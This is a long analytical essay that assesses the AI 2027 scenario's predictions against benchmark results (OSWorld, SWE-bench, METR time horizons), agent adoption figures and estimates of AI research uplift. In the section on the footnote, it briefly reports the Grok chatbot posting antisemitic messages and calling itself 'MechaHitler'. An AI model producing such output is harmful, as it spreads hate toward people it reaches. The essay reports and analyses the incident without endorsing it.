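A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* argued against counting scores from parallel attempts, because the attempts may cost more than paying a person and the program that picks the best one might not work on other code. The post's author answered that benchmarks measure capability, not cost. Both positions are defensible, but a grader has to use the same one for the starting score and the final score.

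The commenter also noticed that the post had used OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the test named in the forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 28% on the old version and about 36% on the new one, while OpenAI Operator's score fell from 38% to 31%, so there is no simple way to convert scores between the two.

Success rates also depend on how graders count partial hits. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, ends with predictions that its authors grade a year later. Of 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if each partial hit earns half a point.

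### Grok and the footnote

AI 2027 predicted that in late 2025 ordinary use would no longer lead to incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". One such incident is enough to refute the prediction, and the AI Futures Project agreed in its February grading that this one was as extreme as the earlier ones.

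However, a footnote to the prediction says the earlier incidents were interesting because they did not seem to result from users "prompting or otherwise encouraging" the AI, and adds that people who try will still get models to say all sorts of things. The authors described the Grok episode as a mixture of prompted and autonomous behaviour and called it "a potential counterexample". Without the footnote, the prediction plainly failed. With it, the prediction holds if any encouragement from users excludes an incident, but probably failed if the footnote excludes only incidents that users mainly caused.

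The scenario's footnote excluded prompted statements in advance, with good reason, since anyone can coax a chatbot into saying something terrible. But a chatbot on a social network is nearly always replying to somebody, so a strict reading would excuse almost anything it posts. A looser reading fits the footnote's purpose better, and on that reading the prediction looks like a miss. That miss is awkward to count in a measure of pace, because the scenario was too optimistic about how models would behave.

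### Why the story has no Brier score

Forecasters usually avoid arguments over hits and near misses by attaching a probability to each prediction. They can then compute a Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to prediction i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

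AI 2027 gives almost no probabilities (pᵢ) to put into the formula. Treating each sentence as a forecast of 100% would be unfair, because Lifland told AXRP that any single thing the authors wrote would be unlikely. If they privately gave a detail a 15% chance and it doesn't happen, their real belief scores 0.02, which is very good, but a grader who reads the sentence as a certainty gives them 1, the worst possible score. If it does happen, the same grader gives them a perfect 0 for something they thought improbable.

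In a comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lifland confirmed that he sees roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least as fast as in the story. This is the nearest thing to a probability for the whole story. Because it is a single forecast, it will produce only one score, after 2027.

In March 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put their own probabilities on events listed in *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* They gave a 70% chance to the leading company having annual revenue of $45 billion and a 9% chance to China nationalising AI research. These probabilities can receive Brier scores, but the scores would measure the traders' accuracy rather than the scenario's. Traders also gave a 28% chance that a model trained with 10^27 operations had been released by the end of 2025, although that deadline had passed months earlier. Companies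 rarely publish their training compute, so even a precise question with a probability attached may have no clear answer.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 come closer to the ideal. In January she chose five kinds of task and named two achievements for each, an easier one she thought about 80% likely by the end of the year and a harder one she thought about 20% likely. She checked all ten in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By then, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but hadn't organised a wedding.

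One of the harder tasks was to write a paper that a top mathematics or computer science journal could publish. AI systems had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several readers doubted that the systems could explain the results well enough to produce the paper unaided. Cotra judged the prediction ambiguous as worded but "beaten in spirit". Counting the paper as done would raise her Brier score from 0.04 to 0.10 if AI systems complete all five easier tasks by December and none of the other harder ones.

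### Who does the grading

Forecasters who grade their own predictions know what they meant, but they also have a reputation to protect. The AI 2027 forecasters decided how to grade ambiguous cases, which old forecasts to retire and how to combine the rest. They publish their spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculations, and their harsh grade for research uplift suggests that they aren't just choosing whatever flatters them. But readers can't tell whether an unconscious preference influenced their smaller choices.

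AI graders have different weaknesses. Cotra delegated much of her August check to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which gave conflicting answers on whether an AI could yet organise a child's birthday party. Fable answered that one probably already had, without anyone documenting it. It also initially answered that AI could already make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph, because several start-ups seemed to sell that. When Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they found simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. AI graders that search the web may mistake advertising for evidence, so a person has to ask for actual examples.

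Claude, a product of one of the companies under discussion, did the analysis for Harris's scorecard and helped research the mid-2026 one, so it was assessing forecasts about its maker's industry. The scorecards also draw on one another, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The mid-2026 grader used findings from both earlier audits of *Situational Awareness*, and the keeper of the 53-prediction tracker checks statuses against the AI Futures Project's own grades.

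Fixing the criteria in advance would remove much of this discretion. The mid-2026 grader of *Situational Awareness* partly did this by stating what would change each verdict. For example, the "wrong" verdict on open-source models returns to "open" if they trail the best proprietary models by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row. With criteria fixed in advance, AI 2027's claim about personal assistants could have read: "By 31 December 2025, fewer than 5% of American adults will use a computer-operating agent every week, according to a named survey; 80% likely." The 5% and 80% are invented for illustration.

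A scorecard would also need a rule for when a measure is discontinued. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion from medium to high during 2025. The median forecast was 40%, but in April OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the question ended without an answer.

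## Unreliable personal agents: the forecast for 2025 and what followed

The mid-2025 chapter of *AI 2027*, "Stumbling Agents", describes personal assistants that order burritos and add up spreadsheets, checking with the user before buying anything. They look impressive in hand-picked examples but are unreliable in daily use, and few people adopt them. Meanwhile, coding agents take instructions through workplace chat and sometimes save days of work, and research agents spend half an hour searching the internet to answer one question. Many companies find some use for agents.

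A lot of this was already true when the scenario came out. Customers could already buy Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and Devin, a coding agent. OpenAI had also launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour, in February 2025. The line about the best agents costing hundreds of dollars a month has a footnote listing prices at the time: $200 a month for OpenAI's top subscription and $500 for Devin. It took little foresight to predict that all this would still be true in August, or that there would be funny stories about botched tasks.

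Two claims were riskier. One was that assistants better than Operator would still not attract many users, while specialised agents began to change coding and research. The other was that agents would score 65% on OSWorld, up from Operator's 38%.

### The rise and fall of ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It worked in a virtual browser, and OpenAI intended it for tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The release post opened with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia, which the AI Futures Project considered similar to the burrito order.

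Around its launch, 4 million paying subscribers used OpenAI's agent each week. Within a few months, fewer than 1 million did, according to *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* (Palazzolo and Muppidi, The Information), which cites an unnamed source with knowledge of the project. The peak was about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying weekly users and 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent. It also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

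The agent clearly fell short of OpenAI's own target, so the scenario was right about low usage. This prediction also went against the view of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written at the start of 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The correct prediction of low usage is therefore more informative than the correct prediction of high prices, even though its wording was vague.

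In the scenario, people avoid agents because the agents are unreliable, which was probably only part of the actual reason. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* listed reliability among the problems, along with speed and security. But The Information's source said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browsing agent, and making fewer mistakes doesn't solve that. OpenAI turned to narrower products with an obvious purpose, such as Shopping Research, which recommends things to buy.

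Agents could also do less shopping than in the advertisements the scenario imagined. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* noted that agents could make purchases on Shopify and Etsy, but not yet on DoorDash, the delivery service in the burrito example.

### From 38% to 83.5% on OSWorld

OSWorld consists of 361 small tasks on a Linux computer, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation or filling an image's background with green. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the files and settings are correct. Epoch AI reviewed every task and found most of them simple. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and the test's creators found that people needed a median of two minutes per task.

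Scores rose slowly until July 2025, when wingspan's check found a best score of 45.2%, and then rose quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September, and Agent S3, a system that made ten attempts with GPT-5 and chose among them, reached 70% on 3 October. This was about seven weeks ahead of a straight line between the scenario's two forecasts, but the year-end score of 72.6% was almost exactly on the line.

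This was a good forecast. It was about a month late but more aggressive than most, since the median respondent in the survey Epoch AI analysed expected a lower score four months later.

It is less clear how much of the rise came from better agents. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the group that created OSWorld, revised most of the task instructions, and has since changed about another 10%. Repairing a faulty task can raise the score without the agents improving. Epoch AI also found that 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. An agent can therefore gain many points by getting better at programming, without getting much better at using menus and buttons.

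A commenter on wingspan's post had expected scores to stall at around 70%, because some tasks use live websites that change after the answers are fixed. Instead, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% by June 2026, above the 80% the scenario had predicted for early 2026. The scenario's footnotes give inconsistent human scores for comparison, with one putting a skilled non-expert at 70% and another at 80%. The test's creators measured 72%.

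### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab published a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), in June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a banking site, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the old test, completed 20.6% of the new tasks.

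It made some progress on the others. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, which allows two different scores. Let sᵢ be the share of the credit that an agent earns on task i, from 0 to 1, and let N be the number of tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring unfamiliar software, defines the scores as follows:

partial score = 100 × (Σ sᵢ) / N

all-or-nothing score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

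An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and an all-or-nothing score of zero. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and earned full credit on 20.6% of the tasks, so it averaged about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the company's new model. By coincidence, the best score on the old OSWorld at the end of 2025 was also 72.6%.

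| Score | Agent | Test | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.6% | Best at end of 2025 | OSWorld, 361 tasks | Share of tasks passed |
| 83.5% | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld, repaired version | Share of tasks passed |
| 20.6% | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Share of tasks with full credit |
| 54.8% | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, 108 tasks | Average credit per task |
| 72.6% | GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, 82 offline tasks | Average credit per task |

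The nearest equivalent to Astra's 72.6% is Opus 4.8's 54.8%, though the two are not fully comparable because OpenAI used an August release of the test and only the 82 tasks that work without internet access. Comparing Astra's score with the 20.6% from June would misleadingly suggest that agents became more than three times as good in three months. Tools also affect the scores. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) could run typed commands as well as click, while most of the official baselines could only operate the screen.

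Astra's partial score can't be converted into an all-or-nothing score either. If Astra earned 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed, as Opus 4.8 did, it completed about 52% of the tasks. If it earned 60% on its failures, it completed only about 32%. The difference matters to anyone who wants to hand over a whole job, because an expense claim with one wrong figure may be rejected.

The June results fit the scenario's early-2026 chapter well. Its Agent-1 scores 80% on OSWorld but is bad at long tasks, even simple ones, and AI 2027 compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". XLANG Lab found that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. People already knew in 2025 that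 agents struggled with long tasks. The scenario's more interesting prediction, which proved correct, was that this weakness would persist after agents had matched people on short ones.

The scenario was less accurate about how agents deal with their users. Its assistants "check in with you as needed", but the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* tended to guess when they should have asked. OpenAI claims that Astra now asks when the answer could change the outcome. OpenAI also reported that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so slowness may be less of an obstacle than it was for ChatGPT agent.

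### Agents at work in 2026

In McKinsey's annual AI survey for 2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). That figure comprised 23% who were scaling agents up somewhere in the business and 39% who were still experimenting, according to the Montana Standard. The scenario's claim that many companies would find ways to use agents was therefore correct, but "many" is so vague that almost any result would have fit.

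A year later, the growth was all in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. The share of respondents whose organisations were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, and stayed at 22% at smaller companies. A company counted if it was scaling agents in even one business function, most commonly IT, knowledge management or software engineering. So the 40% includes companies where most office workers may never use an agent.

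Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the 39% of a year earlier. The question covered all uses of AI, including chatbots, so the figure isn't a success rate for agents. Still, any clear gain from agents should have shown up in the answers, which suggests that agents had raised profits at no more than about a third of the organisations. By contrast, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive themselves. About 20% said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, so the scenario's point about expensive agents was still relevant a year later.

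Agents did catch on in coding, judging by OpenAI's user numbers. Codex, its coding agent, passed 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and had roughly 8 million by mid-July. The Next Web (2026) put the total at about 10 million including ChatGPT Work, a more general agent that works across a person's apps and files, but cautioned that this was an unaudited company estimate. ChatGPT itself was approaching 1 billion weekly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, so the two agents together had about 1% as many users as the chatbot.

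More than a million people were using Codex, a specialised coding agent, for work other than software, about as many as still used ChatGPT agent after its decline. The scenario was right that specialised agents would take off before personal assistants did. Its statement that assistants "struggle to get widespread usage" was still fair for OpenAI's products in July 2026, almost a year after the period it was meant to describe.

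## Coding benchmarks and task horizons as yardsticks

One of AI 2027's clearest misses was its prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and writes a repair. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, including some that failed before the repair and some that already passed, to check that the repair fixes the problem without breaking anything else. The score is the share of problems on which all these tests pass.

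Models would have had to solve almost half of the problems they still failed to rise from 72% to the 85% forecast for mid-2025. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%, which meant solving less than a tenth of them. The AI Futures Project called this surprisingly slow. Even the best score in December was below the figure forecast for August.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, just below the forecast. The real ceiling is higher because correct solutions will sometimes pass the faulty tests, but those tests probably explain part of the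 slow progress.

The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate their scores. So 74.5% may understate or overstate what the models of August 2025 could do, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The forecast of 85% was still wrong, since the forecasters chose a public test that already had its faults when the best score was 72%. But the miss is poor evidence that coding ability itself was behind schedule.

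### How METR turns test results into hours

A percentage score stops being useful once models solve nearly every task. METR's time horizon has no fixed maximum, so forecasters prefer it for long extrapolations, but measuring it requires tasks that are still too hard for the best models.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task, with bonuses for speed or success. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to the blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow attempt has less influence on the geometric mean. AI models then try the same tasks with no time limit.

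Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, a step that Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes before criticising the tasks. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting P(t) to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/k).

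A model can therefore improve through a higher h or a steeper curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August 2025 that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon barely changed, and k fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. In the comments on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a reader found a similar divergence odd because the two horizons had historically risen together.

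Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out that nobody has data for 95% or 99% success, rates that matter more to anyone who depends on the work. Extending Opus 4.5's curve to 95% would give a horizon of about two minutes. A fitted curve isn't trustworthy that far from its midpoint, but the calculation shows that a 50% horizon of nearly five hours implies little about reliability.

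### The error in the original graph

AI 2027 used the 80% horizon, and its graph showed that horizon reaching about four hours by the end of 2025. After METR measured GPT-5 at 25 minutes, a reader in tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve. To keep up with the curve, another model released that year would have needed roughly eight times GPT-5's horizon, and none came close.

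The reader was right about the graph, but it misrepresented the AI Futures Project's April 2025 timelines model. In February 2026, the project therefore graded the same AI progress twice, giving it a pace of 0.66 against the erroneous curve and 1.04 against a central path from the model. About nine months after publication, a pace of 0.66 means that the erroneous curve had reached METR's measured value after six months, around the start of October 2025. A pace of 1.04 means that the central path would have taken slightly more than nine months to reach it.

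The corrected path is fairer to grade, but a pace of 1.04 is less impressive than it sounds. The path comes from the middle of the model runs that produce a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. Such a path has to accelerate, so its early part looks much like steady doubling, and METR's 2025 results could fit both. The figure also includes an adjustment for a change in METR's tests. The authors say the pace would have been between 0.66 and 1.04 if they had used their newer model in April 2025.

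### Three weeks or a year by December

The two models diverge in 2026. By the end of the year, the old model's central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours), while a path from the newer model, tuned by hand to match the scenario's speed, reaches about one working year (2,000 hours).

| Model or forecast | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
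| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Erroneous graph | End of 2025 | – | 4 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 h | 4 h |
| Central path, April 2025 model | End of 2026 | – | About 120 h |
| Path from newer model | End of 2026 | – | About 2,000 h |

METR measured GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on its older set of tasks, so part of the jump to Mythos may come from the larger set it has used since January 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method as otherwise unchanged.

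Going from four hours to 120 is almost five doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would take about 20 months, until late 2027. So even the lower of the two forecasts for December 2026 requires a large acceleration after Mythos, and the higher one requires nine doublings.

Forecasters disagreed about whether even the four-month rate would last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed part of this growth to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of computing power.

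The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had been more cautious. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that task horizons had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, but he suspected that a single jump with OpenAI's o3 model explained the difference. He expected a doubling time of 170 days from then on. Starting from GPT-5, that rate would have produced a 50% horizon of just under five hours in February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 that month, so his forecast was probably too slow, although the bottom of METR's uncertainty range was five hours.

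Kokotajlo and colleagues moved the other way in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's new set of tasks, the results of new models on it, and a closer analysis of the older data. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement brings his forecast forward by about six months, which a grader who looks only at the speed of the trend would miss.

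### METR's November update

By spring 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, and that METR could only place the model's 50% horizon between 5 and 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Mythos followed soon after, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

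On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new tests of public models on work relevant to AI research and notes the difficulty of measurement. METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and others that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

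In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results matter for AI 2027 because its later chapters depend on AI that can choose research directions as well as write code. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because the choice may take months to prove right or wrong. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures.

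The judgement tasks also create a problem for the time horizon itself, which assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. A model may handle a coding task that takes a person 16 hours but fail to judge an argument that a person can read in minutes. If many tasks are like this, the time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty for AI, and adding longer coding tasks will not solve this problem.

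Long tasks are also harder to time. People in the original study had at most eight hours for a task. One successful attempt at a three-week task would take 120 hours of a skilled person's time, and METR would want several attempts, so it has to rely more on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much errors in the human times matter. METR treats these times as exact, although some come from a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that nobody completed. Allowing for that uncertainty, and for people's failed attempts, changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

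An error of that kind mostly cancels when a grader compares METR's results with a forecast in METR's units, because it also affects the forecast's starting value. It doesn't cancel in estimates of how close AI is to doing a month of real work. ErnestScribbler also named a bias that could distort the doubling time. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take everyone else, and only METR has the data to check this.

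Even a perfect test might not settle whether the forecast of a one-year horizon was right. Greenblatt expected horizons to lose much of their meaning beyond one month at 80% success, because the relationship between an AI's measured horizon and its practical abilities would become less predictable.

### Sixteen minutes of real work

Witkin had already objected that METR's tasks are unlike ordinary jobs. A program must be able to score them, they involve no other agents, they rarely limit resources, and mistakes have only minor consequences. METR listed these differences itself. It also warned in its November report on Anthropic that easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

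In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used figures from inside two AI companies to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He then converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units, using the rule of thumb that every five points doubles the 80% horizon. This gave horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the estimates from company figures. He put the original AI 2027 forecast at more than 100 times the real value.

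Data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) broadly support the 16-minute figure. The paper gives success rates for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. As a rough check, one can place these two groups at their geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draw the type of curve METR uses through them.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
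|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | – |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools, but this calculation does not adjust for these. The calculation also extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes.

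Naam's claim about growth depends heavily on the success rate used. He is right that the 80% horizon hardly moved, and 80% is a fair choice because AI 2027 used it too. But the 50% horizon in the same data doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. METR's own 80% results also stalled in the second half of 2025, between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, before Mythos reached four hours on the newer tasks. A few slow months at 80% are therefore weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. The chart Google published with its Gemini Argon model covers a single period, so there is no trend to check.

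Differences in how well programmers know the code can also explain part of the gap in level. METR times programmers with general skills, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledged. The people who set tasks at OpenAI are specialists, so in the most favourable case, Naam's gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to three or four times.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers might also be giving its agents different work as the models improved, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rates understate the improvement if researchers now hand over harder problems of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid the agents' weak spots. The kind of work matters, since agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring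 training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

Others have begun to use Naam's argument against short timelines in general. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's chart in reply to a critic who had extrapolated METR's trend and similar ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who reads a benchmark horizon as hours of real work, but it is less fair as a criticism of AI 2027, which predicted performance on METR-style tasks and said that real work might lag well behind.

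However, the forecast also looks too high on METR's scale. Naam's conversion gives nine hours at most, and the forecast of three working weeks is about 13 times as long. He also cited an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, but that probably refers to a 50% success rate.

Performance on real work matters most for the step from long task horizons to automated research. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that full automation of research engineering would probably come about two years after AI could do month-long benchmark tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's figures give some support for a delay of this kind. If the delay is as long as he thought, a 2027 takeoff would be very unlikely even if METR's trend holds.

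## How much AI speeds up AI research

Longer task horizons matter to AI 2027 because they should let AI do more of the work of building better AI. The scenario's takeoff depends on research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress, rising from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 in September 2027, when OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of ordinary progress every week. If uplift doesn't rise, the takeoff won't happen in 2027, even if the scenario's revenue and data centre forecasts are accurate.

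### How a coding gain shrinks

Estimates of how much AI helped in 2025 and 2026 range from a slowdown to a 12-fold gain, partly because some cover coding, some cover research and others cover the speed of overall progress. A large gain in coding can lead to only a small gain in overall progress.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project takes ten days, of which four go on coding and six on everything else. An AI that makes coding five times as fast cuts the four days to 0.8. The project now takes 6.8 days, so research uplift is 10/6.8, or 1.47. Even instant coding would leave the other six days, which limits the uplift to 1.67. If coding takes a share c of the time and AI makes it k times as fast, then

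research uplift = 1 / (1 − c + c/k).

Since the scenario attributes about half of all progress to computing power,

speed of overall progress = (1 + research uplift) / 2.

A research uplift of 1.47 therefore makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Coding at five times the speed has added about a quarter.

These results happen to be close to the scenario's figures for early 2026, which are a research uplift of 1.5 and an overall speed of 1.25. For the end of 2026, the scenario lists an uplift of 1.9, which corresponds to a speed of 1.45.

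The example assumes researchers keep doing the same projects. If writing code takes almost no time, they will probably choose projects that need more of it, and the gain could be larger than the formula allows.

### The trial that found a slowdown

METR's 2025 trial, which led the AI Futures Project to lower its starting estimate, measured coding uplift directly. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of about 0.84, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

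METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and got speedup estimates of 1.04 to 1.2, but called the data an unreliable signal. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably among them, which would make the estimates too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't properly time people who ran several agents at once. After talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

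Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI tools improve, because participants must be willing to work without them. This trial also covered open-source programmers, whose uplift matters less to the scenario than that of researchers inside the AI companies. Most of the evidence about those researchers comes from the companies themselves.

### What Anthropic's staff report

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, who could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude, mainly the tedious part (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Later surveys asked how much more productive AI made people, and the reported gains rose quickly. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk suspected that these numbers were inflated, in a thread that wunan reposted on LessWrong. The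 figure for Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was 4x.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defined that last claim precisely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI accelerates labour fourfold if Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI and instead have technical staff who each did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were having such an effect.

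METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

In METR's own survey (2026), the median estimate of how much AI increased the value of respondents' work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the measure. For speed, it was 3 times. METR expected the estimate for speed to be higher, since people can do a task much faster without the result being worth much more. On one question about value, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with a trial that found a slowdown that spring, although the trial had different participants.

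### Code written and research led by Claude

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write all of software engineers' code within a year. That was too bold, though not wildly so for his own company. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed, because an engineer who used to spend ten minutes typing a function may now spend ten minutes describing it and checking the result.

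Anthropic also reported that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

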